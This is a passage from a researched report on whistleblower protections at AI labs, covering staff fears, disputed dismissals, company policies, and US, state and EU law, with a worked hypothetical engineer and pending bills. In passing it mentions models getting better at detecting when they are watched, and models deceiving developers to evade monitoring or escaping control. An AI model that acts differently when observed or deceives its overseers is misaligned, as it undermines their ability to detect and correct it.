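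Others spoke openly that September. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam said that models were getting better at telling when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right, the people with the most equity are also the most worried, so large holdings don't stop people from seeing the danger, though they may still affect what people say. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. They might do this to protect the share price, or because they don't want to seem hysterical.

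### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, as relayed in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, the dismissal followed a leave of absence, and OpenAI's stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee.

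Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. The same article says that an OpenAI advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider adult mode.

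The suspicious timing proves little, because an executive in charge of product policy probably objects to launches fairly often, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. To judge the dismissal, outsiders would need to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who supported the launch. Neither side has published this, and OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to, since it owes the colleague some privacy. Both explanations could be partly true, if the complaint was genuine and managers were glad to lose a critic.

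Staff who stayed at OpenAI may not know why she lost her job either. Any who believe it was for objecting will be more careful about objecting themselves, whatever the real reason was.

A court may settle a similar dispute at xAI. Devin Kim, a former engineer there, says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. He claims he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). According to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, he is seeking damages and the return of equity he forfeited. Kim's allegations are unproven, but a lawsuit lets his lawyers demand internal messages and question managers under oath.

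### Surveys of lab staff

No published survey gives a reliable figure for how many AI-lab employees fear retaliation. The closest evidence comes from AIWI's interviews with current and former staff and contractors. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, says a "large share" of them did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system, but doesn't say how many people AIWI interviewed, how it found them or exactly what it asked.

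The page also quotes two anonymous insiders. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. The other expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". At least one former insider said managers automatically learned when an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is accurate, taking the training could alert managers that an employee has concerns.

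A manager could retaliate against a critic by recommending a smaller share grant at her next review or moving her to less important work. Either might cost her hundreds of thousands of dollars without giving her anything definite to complain about, and the retaliation would be much harder to prove than if she had been dismissed.

AIWI has since opened a larger anonymous survey with Coventry University. Employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover what concerns they might raise, what would stop them, how their company evaluates concerns and where they could report them. No results appear to be public yet.

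AIWI has to keep survey respondents anonymous while checking that they work at a lab. It lets them leave out their employer's name and includes questions only an insider could answer. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its website, but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. The two statements may refer to different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably hesitate to take the survey.

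A bigger problem is that employees who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees fear retaliation. If 3% of them respond, along with 1% of the others, the survey gets 30 answers from fearful staff and 40 from the rest. The result would be that 43% fear retaliation, when the true figure is 20%. If fear made people less likely to respond, the survey would underestimate the figure instead.

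The Movchan Agency survey, in which 40% of the silent workers blamed fear of losing equity or vesting, has the same weakness. No other published survey of AI workers appears to include questions about equity. Broader research also suggests that the workplace matters. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led a 2026 University of Manchester study of AI engineers, concluded that training individual engineers harder would not make AI more ethical unless their working conditions changed. Her study was not specifically about the leading labs.

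Staff inside the labs were already worried before OpenAI's exit agreement became public in May 2024. In March, a co-author of a government-commissioned report told TIME that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate" (Perrigo, 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*).

A lab could easily run a better survey than any of these. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, suggests a target of at least 70% of staff agreeing in an anonymised survey with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No lab appears to have published such a result.

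### What the company policies cover

A whistleblowing policy sets out what staff can report, who receives the report and how the company will protect them. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and Anthropic followed more than a year later. AIWI had been campaigning since July 2025 for all the main labs to publish their policies. One company, which AIWI has not named, responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing theirs.

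After Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, four of six major AI companies still had not published theirs, by AIWI's count. Google promises not to retaliate in its public code of conduct, and Meta's code mentions an unpublished whistleblower policy. xAI has no public policy. It has said that its staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, and it gave the Future of Life Institute some details of its reporting channels and protections in a 2025 questionnaire.

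The Future of Life Institute scored the policies on 29 items, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for the most relevant items, each out of ten.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy public | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
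| Lets investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a channel run by an outside provider | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Has a separate channel for reports about executives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects going to the media as a last resort | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| States that NDAs and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
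| Names an impartial person to receive reports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Overall score | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three overall scores are too close to rank those three companies. The institute gave a zero wherever it had no information, so a zero for xAI, which answered only an earlier questionnaire, may mean just that. Google's high marks come largely from questionnaire answers, which are less useful to an employee than a published promise she could show a lawyer.

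Former staff of every company in the table except xAI should be able to use most of these channels, since the first scored item covers former staff and the other four companies scored at least seven on it. OpenAI and Anthropic lost marks on that item, but the index does not show which groups they left out. AIWI said it needed to clarify how far Anthropic's policy covers research partners and the extended workforce. It also wanted to know the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects internal reports about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

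Anthropic's policy is mainly about such breaches, so it might not cover an employee who thought that Anthropic was following its own rules but that the rules were too weak. In an earlier questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they covered "credible safety concerns that may not violate specific policies", and at least one said it did. Such coverage would have helped Coxon most if he had wanted to complain internally.

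### Who investigates, and who keeps the shares

An employee at OpenAI can report through a hotline run by an outside provider, but Transformer noted that the company's channels run through its legal team. The same lawyers would defend OpenAI if the employee later sued, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in her account as well as in the company's conduct. OpenAI updated the policy in January 2026, and The Information reported in a headline that OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic. The institute gave the new version full marks for confirming reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, where Anthropic scored zero, but gave it three out of ten for having an impartial recipient.

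Meta's plans raise a similar problem. The company told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks, under which every report would eventually reach its chief AI officer, among others. He would therefore be one of the people receiving any complaint that he had rushed out a model.

The institute judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but "undermined by active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement". This refers to Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams. In 2026 her lawyer said that he, too, was barred from promoting her book.

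None of the nine companies in the index scored points for checking whether a whistleblower suffered retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for measuring how well its reporting system works. A company that did neither would probably not notice if critics kept receiving smaller share grants.

None of the 29 items covers equity, so a company could get a perfect score even if a whistleblower it dismissed lost every unvested share. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that they could lose lucrative future payouts. The index's questionnaire included a question on whether policies gave victims of retaliation specific remedies, such as compensation or reinstatement. Two companies answered that they had set penalties for people who retaliate, but neither reported a remedy for the victim. Unless her contract said otherwise, an employee who lost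 $16 million of unvested stock in a retaliatory dismissal would probably have to sue to get it back, as Kim is doing.

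## What the law protects now

A researcher who leaves an AI lab in California and warns a government agency about a dangerous but legal model may have no protection against her former employer. If she then tells a newspaper, none of the main American whistleblower laws protects her. Staff who report a breach of the law are much better protected, and several statutes override contracts that would stop them from reporting it. But none of these laws expressly forbids a company from canceling vested equity, so a former employee would have to argue that the cancellation was retaliation.

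### California's general law

Most staff at the leading American labs work in California, where the main protection is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). An employer may not retaliate against an employee who gives information to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had "reasonable cause to believe" that the information revealed a breach of a statute or regulation. The employer also may not punish someone because it thinks she may report something later.

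California's rules of proof favour employees. According to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the employer's decision. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision anyway. Retaliation can include a bad performance review, an unwelcome transfer or a series of smaller actions, so cutting a critic's next share grant could count.

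An employee who wins can get her job back, with lost pay and benefits and compensation for distress. The employer must also pay her a penalty of up to $10,000. That is less than 1% of the $1.44 million in unvested equity that Ingrid, the invented engineer, would lose if her lab dismissed her. A lab risks much more from an employee's lawsuit than from this penalty.

The section is less useful to people who have left their employer. Work Lawyers describes it as protecting current employees, and the text does not mention retaliation by a former employer. It does bar a new employer from punishing someone for reporting a previous one, and section 98.6 gives similar protection to job applicants. These rules could help a whistleblower if other labs blacklist her, though she would need evidence of their reason.

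Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for disclosing trade secrets. A lab could argue that its unpublished test results are trade secrets, and an employee would find it hard to report a failed safety test without revealing the result.

The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* summarises two other parts of the Labor Code that restrict what employers can make staff sign. Section 432.6 bars employers from making any "employment-related benefit" depend on an employee waiving her rights over breaches of the Code. A lab might break this rule if it let a departing employee keep her vested units only if she gave up retaliation claims. The rule is probably the closest California's labour law comes to addressing OpenAI's old exit terms. But it covers waivers of legal claims, not promises to avoid criticising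 the company, and it applies to employees and job applicants, so a lab could argue that it doesn't protect someone who has already left.

Section 232.5 stops employers from requiring staff to keep quiet about their working conditions. An employee who told a reporter that her team worked 80-hour weeks would therefore be better protected than one who described what the team had found.

### The 90-day presumption

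Since January 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected acts. *SB 497* (2023), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that introduced the rule, links the presumption to section 98.6 and the state's equal pay law. Section 98.6, as published by Justia, covers conduct protected by the chapter that contains section 1102.5.

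Suppose Ingrid is still at her lab and tells the state on 1 March that the company has broken the law. If the lab dismisses her by 30 May, it has to rebut the presumption that it did so because of her report. If it waits until June, or gives her a smaller share grant in December, she has to show the connection to her report herself.

The presumption probably does not cover warnings about dangers that involve no violation of law. SB 53, California's AI safety act, protects those warnings in a new chapter of the Labor Code, and section 98.6 does not mention that chapter.

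### What SB 53 added

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), treated Google and Anthropic as covered too. The longer list is probably right, since labs seldom publish how much computing power they use.

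SB 53 gives whistleblowers more violations to report, because large developers must now publish and follow a safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties can rely on section 1102.5. The act also protects some staff who report a danger even when nobody has broken a law.

That second protection has a high threshold. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

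- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage

The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime. A model that helps a criminal gang shut down hospitals would not qualify if people directed the attack, however many patients died. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify either. The only mention of equity in SB 53 is a provision that a fall in its value does not count as property damage.

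An example from Bullock and Arnold, written before the act passed, illustrates the effect. A lab's tests show that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars of damage, but the lab releases it with weak safeguards and misrepresents the results. Bullock and Arnold doubted that an employee who reported this to the government would have any legal recourse if the lab dismissed her. The damage would still fall far short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but she would now have a violation to report if the lab's false statements concerned catastrophic risk or its compliance with its own framework.

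SB 53 protects reports of danger only if they come from a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition does not cover contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, and does not mention former employees.

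A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* questions whether a member of Congress would count as a federal authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director.

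SB 53 is stronger than section 1102.5 on contracts. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban on enforcement should apply to NDAs that staff signed before 2026. SB 53's whistleblower section also has no exception for trade secrets.

A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while a case continues. Under the text published by FindLaw (2026), the judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other staff from reporting, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A covered employee who persuaded a judge that cancelling her units was retaliation might keep them during the case instead of waiting years for compensation.

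It is less clear how the state would respond to her warning. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of reports from covered employees, which should provide the first official evidence of how often employees use the act.

### New York and Illinois

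New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's, but it does not protect whistleblowers. The bill originally did, but legislators removed the protections before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The list of sections published by the New York State Senate includes one headed "Loss of equity" but none on whistleblowing.

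The act does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). California's SB 53 has the same rule. A former employee could use either channel, but neither protects her from retaliation. Most incidents that California counts as critical involve actual harm, so its channel is of little use for warning about harm that hasn't happened yet. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The "cover stories" that insiders described to Axios in November might qualify.

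New York's general labour law is more useful to a worried researcher than its AI act. Section 740 of the Labor Law covers former employees and many individual contractors. It protects someone who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. She may report to a supervisor or a public body, including members of Congress. She must normally try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

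Illinois also has an AI act, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Employees there can already rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. It protects anyone who believes in good faith that their employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", as LawAI quotes it. It also forbids employers to interfere with a former employee's job search because of their whistleblowing. This rule would help against blacklisting, but it does not clearly stop an employer from cancelling shares.

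A safety researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco, even though California passed the better-known AI law.

### Federal law, and what a listing changes

No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, and for particular subjects. The laws most relevant to AI labs concern securities.

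SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that this includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private as well as listed companies and protects former as well as current staff. It was the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. Debevoise reports that the SEC now gives less priority to enforcing it, though the agency used it against Foot Locker in May 2026.

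The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, one of two statutes that deal with retaliation, lets someone punished for reporting a securities violation recover double their lost pay. An employee who lost a year's salary of $280,000 could claim $560,000. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) the Supreme Court ruled that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who loses her job after telling only her manager cannot use it.

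The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 fills that gap at listed companies. It protects staff who report fraud against shareholders, and certain other frauds, to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Its protections override any contract, and an agreement signed before the dispute cannot force an employee into private arbitration. Labor Department rules count former staff as employees. However, the act forbids discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment", so someone who had left would have to argue that her vested shares were among those terms. Employees have only 180 days to complain.

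Google and Meta staff have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's staff gained it when the company listed its shares. OpenAI's staff will normally have to wait until OpenAI does the same. The difference matters most to people who would rather raise a problem internally, since Dodd-Frank already protects staff at either company who report to the SEC.

Even at a publicly listed company, releasing a dangerous model is not always a securities violation. If a company tells investors that it never releases a model that has failed its biological tests, and then releases one, an employee could reasonably report that it had misled shareholders. If its prospectus had instead warned that its models might help someone make a weapon, the same release might not have misled them.

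Neither statute protects someone who goes to the press. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had dismissed for giving information to a newspaper, because the act's list of who may receive a report does not include journalists.

Whistleblowers also need protection from trade-secret law, under which a company can sue and prosecutors can bring charges. Since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to anyone, including former staff, who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI). This immunity does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. It applies to claims under trade-secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of an NDA.

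### Europe

American whistleblower laws may not protect a lab's staff abroad. In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that they did not cover Tayo Daramola, according to Proskauer's *Cal. Lab. Code § 1102.5*. Daramola lived in Montreal and worked for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary under a contract governed by Canadian law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, is broader than most American statutes. It covers former workers, contractors and job applicants. It voids contract terms that waive its protections, and it shields whistleblowers from liability for breaking an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary. It also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule without technically breaking it.

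The directive covers only certain areas of EU law. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (January 2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the directive would begin to cover breaches of the AI Act. That act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could break EU law even if it broke no law in California. Kodama and Chen note that the directive protects only staff whose contracts come under EU law, which would exclude most people at American labs.

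Anyone with inside knowledge can still report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for making these reports anonymously. Anonymity helps a researcher in California more than the directive does, though a lab may be able to guess who sent a detailed report if only a few people saw the test results it describes.

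OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The information need not show a breach of the law, and legal action counts as retaliation. As worded, the promise covers former employees better than SB 53 does. But the companies made it to the EU rather than to their staff, so former employees might have to rely on the AI Office to enforce it.

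Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who disclose, in the public interest, a likely danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so DeepMind could not use a lifelong ban on criticism to stop one. In limited circumstances, workers can make a protected disclosure to the press.

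The table compares the main laws.

| Law | Former staff? | What they may report | To whom | Effect on contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Not expressly | Breach of a law or regulation | Managers, government | Bars policies that block reports, but excludes trade secrets |
| California, SB 53 | Not expressly | Catastrophic danger, or breach of SB 53 | Managers, Attorney General, federal authorities | Bars contracts that block reports |
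| New York, section 740 | Yes | Breach of a law, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers, public bodies | Does not mention NDAs |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Only in part | Breach of a law, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers, government | Bars policies that block reports |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Possible securities violations | SEC | Bars agreements that impede reports |
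| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Yes, under Labor Department rules | Shareholder fraud and some other frauds | Managers, federal agencies, Congress | Contracts cannot waive it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Breaches of certain EU laws | Managers, authorities, sometimes the public | Contracts cannot waive it |

### Ingrid tells the state, then a newspaper

Suppose Ingrid leaves a private Californian lab in autumn 2026, again with $2 million of vested units. She had tested whether the lab's new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and she believes it could lead to thousands of deaths. The lab has followed its own framework and described the risk honestly, so it has broken no American law. In November she sends the test results to California's Attorney General. The office takes no action, and in December she describes the results to a newspaper. The lab then cancels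 her units under a clawback clause in her equity agreement and threatens to sue her for breaching her NDA.

Section 1102.5 does not protect her report to the Attorney General, because she had no violation to report. SB 53 comes closer, because the danger is of a kind the act covers and easily large enough, she reported it to the right office, and her old job made her a covered employee. But she no longer had that job when she reported, and a court could rule either way on whether the act still protects her. Her lawyer could argue that the act would mean little if a lab could punish people as soon as they left, and that courts must interpret SB 53 liberally. The lab could reply that New York's legislators wrote "former employees" into their statute and California's did not.

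She would have had a much stronger case if she had sent the same report a week before resigning, because she would have been a covered employee at the time and the lab would have had to explain why it later cancelled her units. A researcher who plans to resign over a danger therefore has a good legal reason to report it before leaving, even though doing so would put her unvested equity at risk.

If Ingrid had worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect her report even though she had left, provided she had first tried to warn the lab. In Illinois, the danger she reported would qualify, but being a former employee would again be a problem. The securities laws would not help in any state, because the lab had not misled investors and she did not write to the SEC. The federal trade-secret immunity would not help either, because she did not suspect a violation of the law.

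She might have done better to send her evidence to the AI Office. If the lab offered the model in Europe, she could have anonymously reported a suspected breach of the AI Act. If the lab had signed the code of practice, it would also have promised not to sue her for that report.

The newspaper interview is much riskier. None of the American laws in the table protects it, even if the Attorney General ignored her for months. The EU directive would protect her only if she had a contract under EU law. She could then go public about a breach if the authorities had failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if she reasonably believed that the public faced imminent danger.

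The lab may still have difficulty keeping Ingrid's units. A court could refuse to enforce the clawback as unfair, or treat the units as wages she had already earned. California's courts have not settled how far wage law protects equity. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's supreme court let a bank withhold restricted shares from an employee who resigned before they vested, because he had not yet earned them. That reasoning favours Ingrid, whose units had vested. But in *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that stock options were not wages under California law, and let IBM pursue an employee's option gains after he joined a competitor. Ordinary contract and wage law might therefore protect her money better than whistleblower law does, but she could not count on it when she decided whether to speak.

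### Why an unenforceable NDA still deters

Suppose Ingrid's lawyer tells her that a court would almost certainly not enforce the NDA against her report to the state. Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a whistleblower even if the lawsuit would fail. The main reason is that she has to pay to defend herself before anyone rules in her favour.

Suppose that defending the case would cost her $400,000, and that losing it would cost another $1.5 million in damages and the lab's legal fees. If she has a 10% chance of losing, being sued would cost her on average

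$400,000 + 0.10 × $1,500,000 = $550,000

If a new statute cut her chance of losing to 1%, the cost would be

$400,000 + 0.01 × $1,500,000 = $415,000

The law has made her ten times less likely to lose, but the cost of a lawsuit has fallen by only a quarter. To reduce that cost much further, she would need a quick way to end the case or someone else to pay her lawyers.

California offers some help with both. Its "anti-SLAPP" statute lets a person sued for speaking on a public issue ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early and make the other side pay her legal fees. But she may not be able to use that procedure in private arbitration, where OpenAI's 2024 release sent most disputes. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees to an employee who successfully sues a lab, but it has no such provision for one who successfully defends herself against a lab's suit.

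The law also rarely voids an entire NDA. An NDA may validly stop Ingrid from showing the model's design to a competitor but not from showing test results to the Attorney General. Unless the contract explains the exception, she has to work out which documents she may disclose, and to whom. If she sends 40 pages and the law protects only 35, the lab can sue her over the other five.

LawAI points out that a cautious employer may deter whistleblowers unintentionally by writing a very broad NDA just to be safe. The employer usually risks little, because a court that finds a term too broad often just declines to enforce it. SB 53 and Rule 21F-17 change this by making it unlawful even to use certain contracts. But the penalties are small. At the Foot Locker rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would pay about $5 million.

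Telling staff about their rights should reduce the deterrent effect, though the noncompete research suggests some of it would remain. SB 53 requires frontier developers to give covered employees clear notice of their rights, either by displaying it at work or by sending it in writing once a year. It does not require them to send anything to people who have left.

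## Proposals to change the incentives

No American law would clearly stop Ingrid's lab from cancelling her units because she had warned California's Attorney General. Lawmakers, campaigners and researchers have proposed several remedies. The most useful way to judge each is by the financial pressure it would remove: clawback of vested equity, exclusion from tender offers, severance paid for silence, the loss of unvested equity, or the wish to protect the value of one's shares.

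### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered S.1792, in May of that year. The House version is H.R.3460. The bill would protect people who report any of three things:

- a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
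- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology

The second item would fill the largest gap in existing law, because it covers dangers even when no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called this the bill's most important feature and found that the bill met nearly all the criteria in LawAI's own guide. The threshold for danger is also lower than in California's SB 53. A model that helped a criminal gang shut down hospitals could qualify. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has for decades used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in its protections for government employees, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

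The bill covers former employees and current and former contractors. It forbids retaliation in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which fits a dispute over a former employee's vested units much better than the Sarbanes-Oxley wording. A person could report to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

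Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation including legal fees, and "any other appropriate remedy". No contract, including an exit release like OpenAI's from 2024, could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

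### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The Senate sent S.1792 to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and the bill-tracking site BillTrack50 still showed no further action a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a quicker route by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

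The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. It drew on a version that the committee had approved on 16 June and one that the House had passed on 22 July. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain no section on AI whistleblowers. The amendment's fate is unconfirmed, because it could be elsewhere in the bill's nine divisions, which include one for the intelligence agencies and one called "Other Matters".

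A second proposal was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It combined whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

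Combining the two could leave some staff worse off. SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports. Sayidali and colleagues count the draft among the bills that help people only after they have spoken up. If the limit on state laws covered SB 53's ban, Californian safety staff would lose a protection that the draft would not replace.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced one part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, as announced in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It is unclear whether the bill kept the draft's whistleblower protections. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending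 before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### A remedy with and without equity

Gitau and colleagues support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but in July 2026 they listed amendments that AIWI wants Congress to make. One concerns "back pay," which the bill doubles without stating whether it includes shares.

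They think the present text probably lets a whistleblower recover lost equity, both vested and unvested. However, courts have often called such losses speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* the court held that stock options are not "wages". That ruling would not decide Ingrid's case under the federal bill, because the bill uses a different term and she holds units, not options. But a lab's lawyers would certainly cite it, and she would have to decide whether to report before any court had ruled on whether the bill covers lost equity.

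Suppose that instead of resigning after thirty months, Ingrid had been dismissed for reporting a danger, and the lab had cancelled her vested units. Her case takes eighteen months, during which she earns nothing elsewhere and the units stay at $200 each. By the end she has lost $3.86 million: $420,000 in salary, $1.44 million in units that would have vested by then, and $2 million in units that had already vested. The table leaves out interest and legal fees.

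| How the court reads the remedy | Salary, doubled | Unvested units | Vested units | Total | Share of her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity does not count | $840,000 | $0 | $0 | $840,000 | 22% |
| She recovers only vested units | $840,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,840,000 | 74% |
| Back pay includes unvested equity | $840,000 | $2,880,000 | $2,000,000 | $5,720,000 | 148% |

Gitau and colleagues warn of a remedy that covers only 20 to 30% of the real harm, about what Ingrid would get in the first row. They propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay, which would give her at least the award in the third row. Even then, she might lose her case. If she were sure the lab would retaliate, she would need more than a 67% chance of winning for the expected award to cover her loss.

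The wording matters even more to people who have already left. If Ingrid had resigned before the lab cancelled her units, she would have lost no salary to retaliation, so doubling her lost salary would give her nothing. She would have to base her whole claim on the general terms "compensatory damages" and "any other appropriate remedy".

Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that expressly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation. This would do more for departing staff than doubling their back pay. The sentence should also name exclusion from tender offers, which could cost Ingrid $600,000 even if the lab cancelled none of her equity. It would also help if courts returned the units themselves, so that nobody had to estimate the value of a private company.

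### Before the report, and beyond the government

The bill forbids an employer to threaten someone for an act she has already done, but it does not address exit agreements that discourage her from acting in the first place. Gitau and colleagues want to copy SEC Rule 21F-17, which bans attempts to impede reports even if the attempts fail. Under their draft, a lab could not impose, maintain or threaten to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. This test is a good one because employees seldom know which of the promises they signed a court would enforce.

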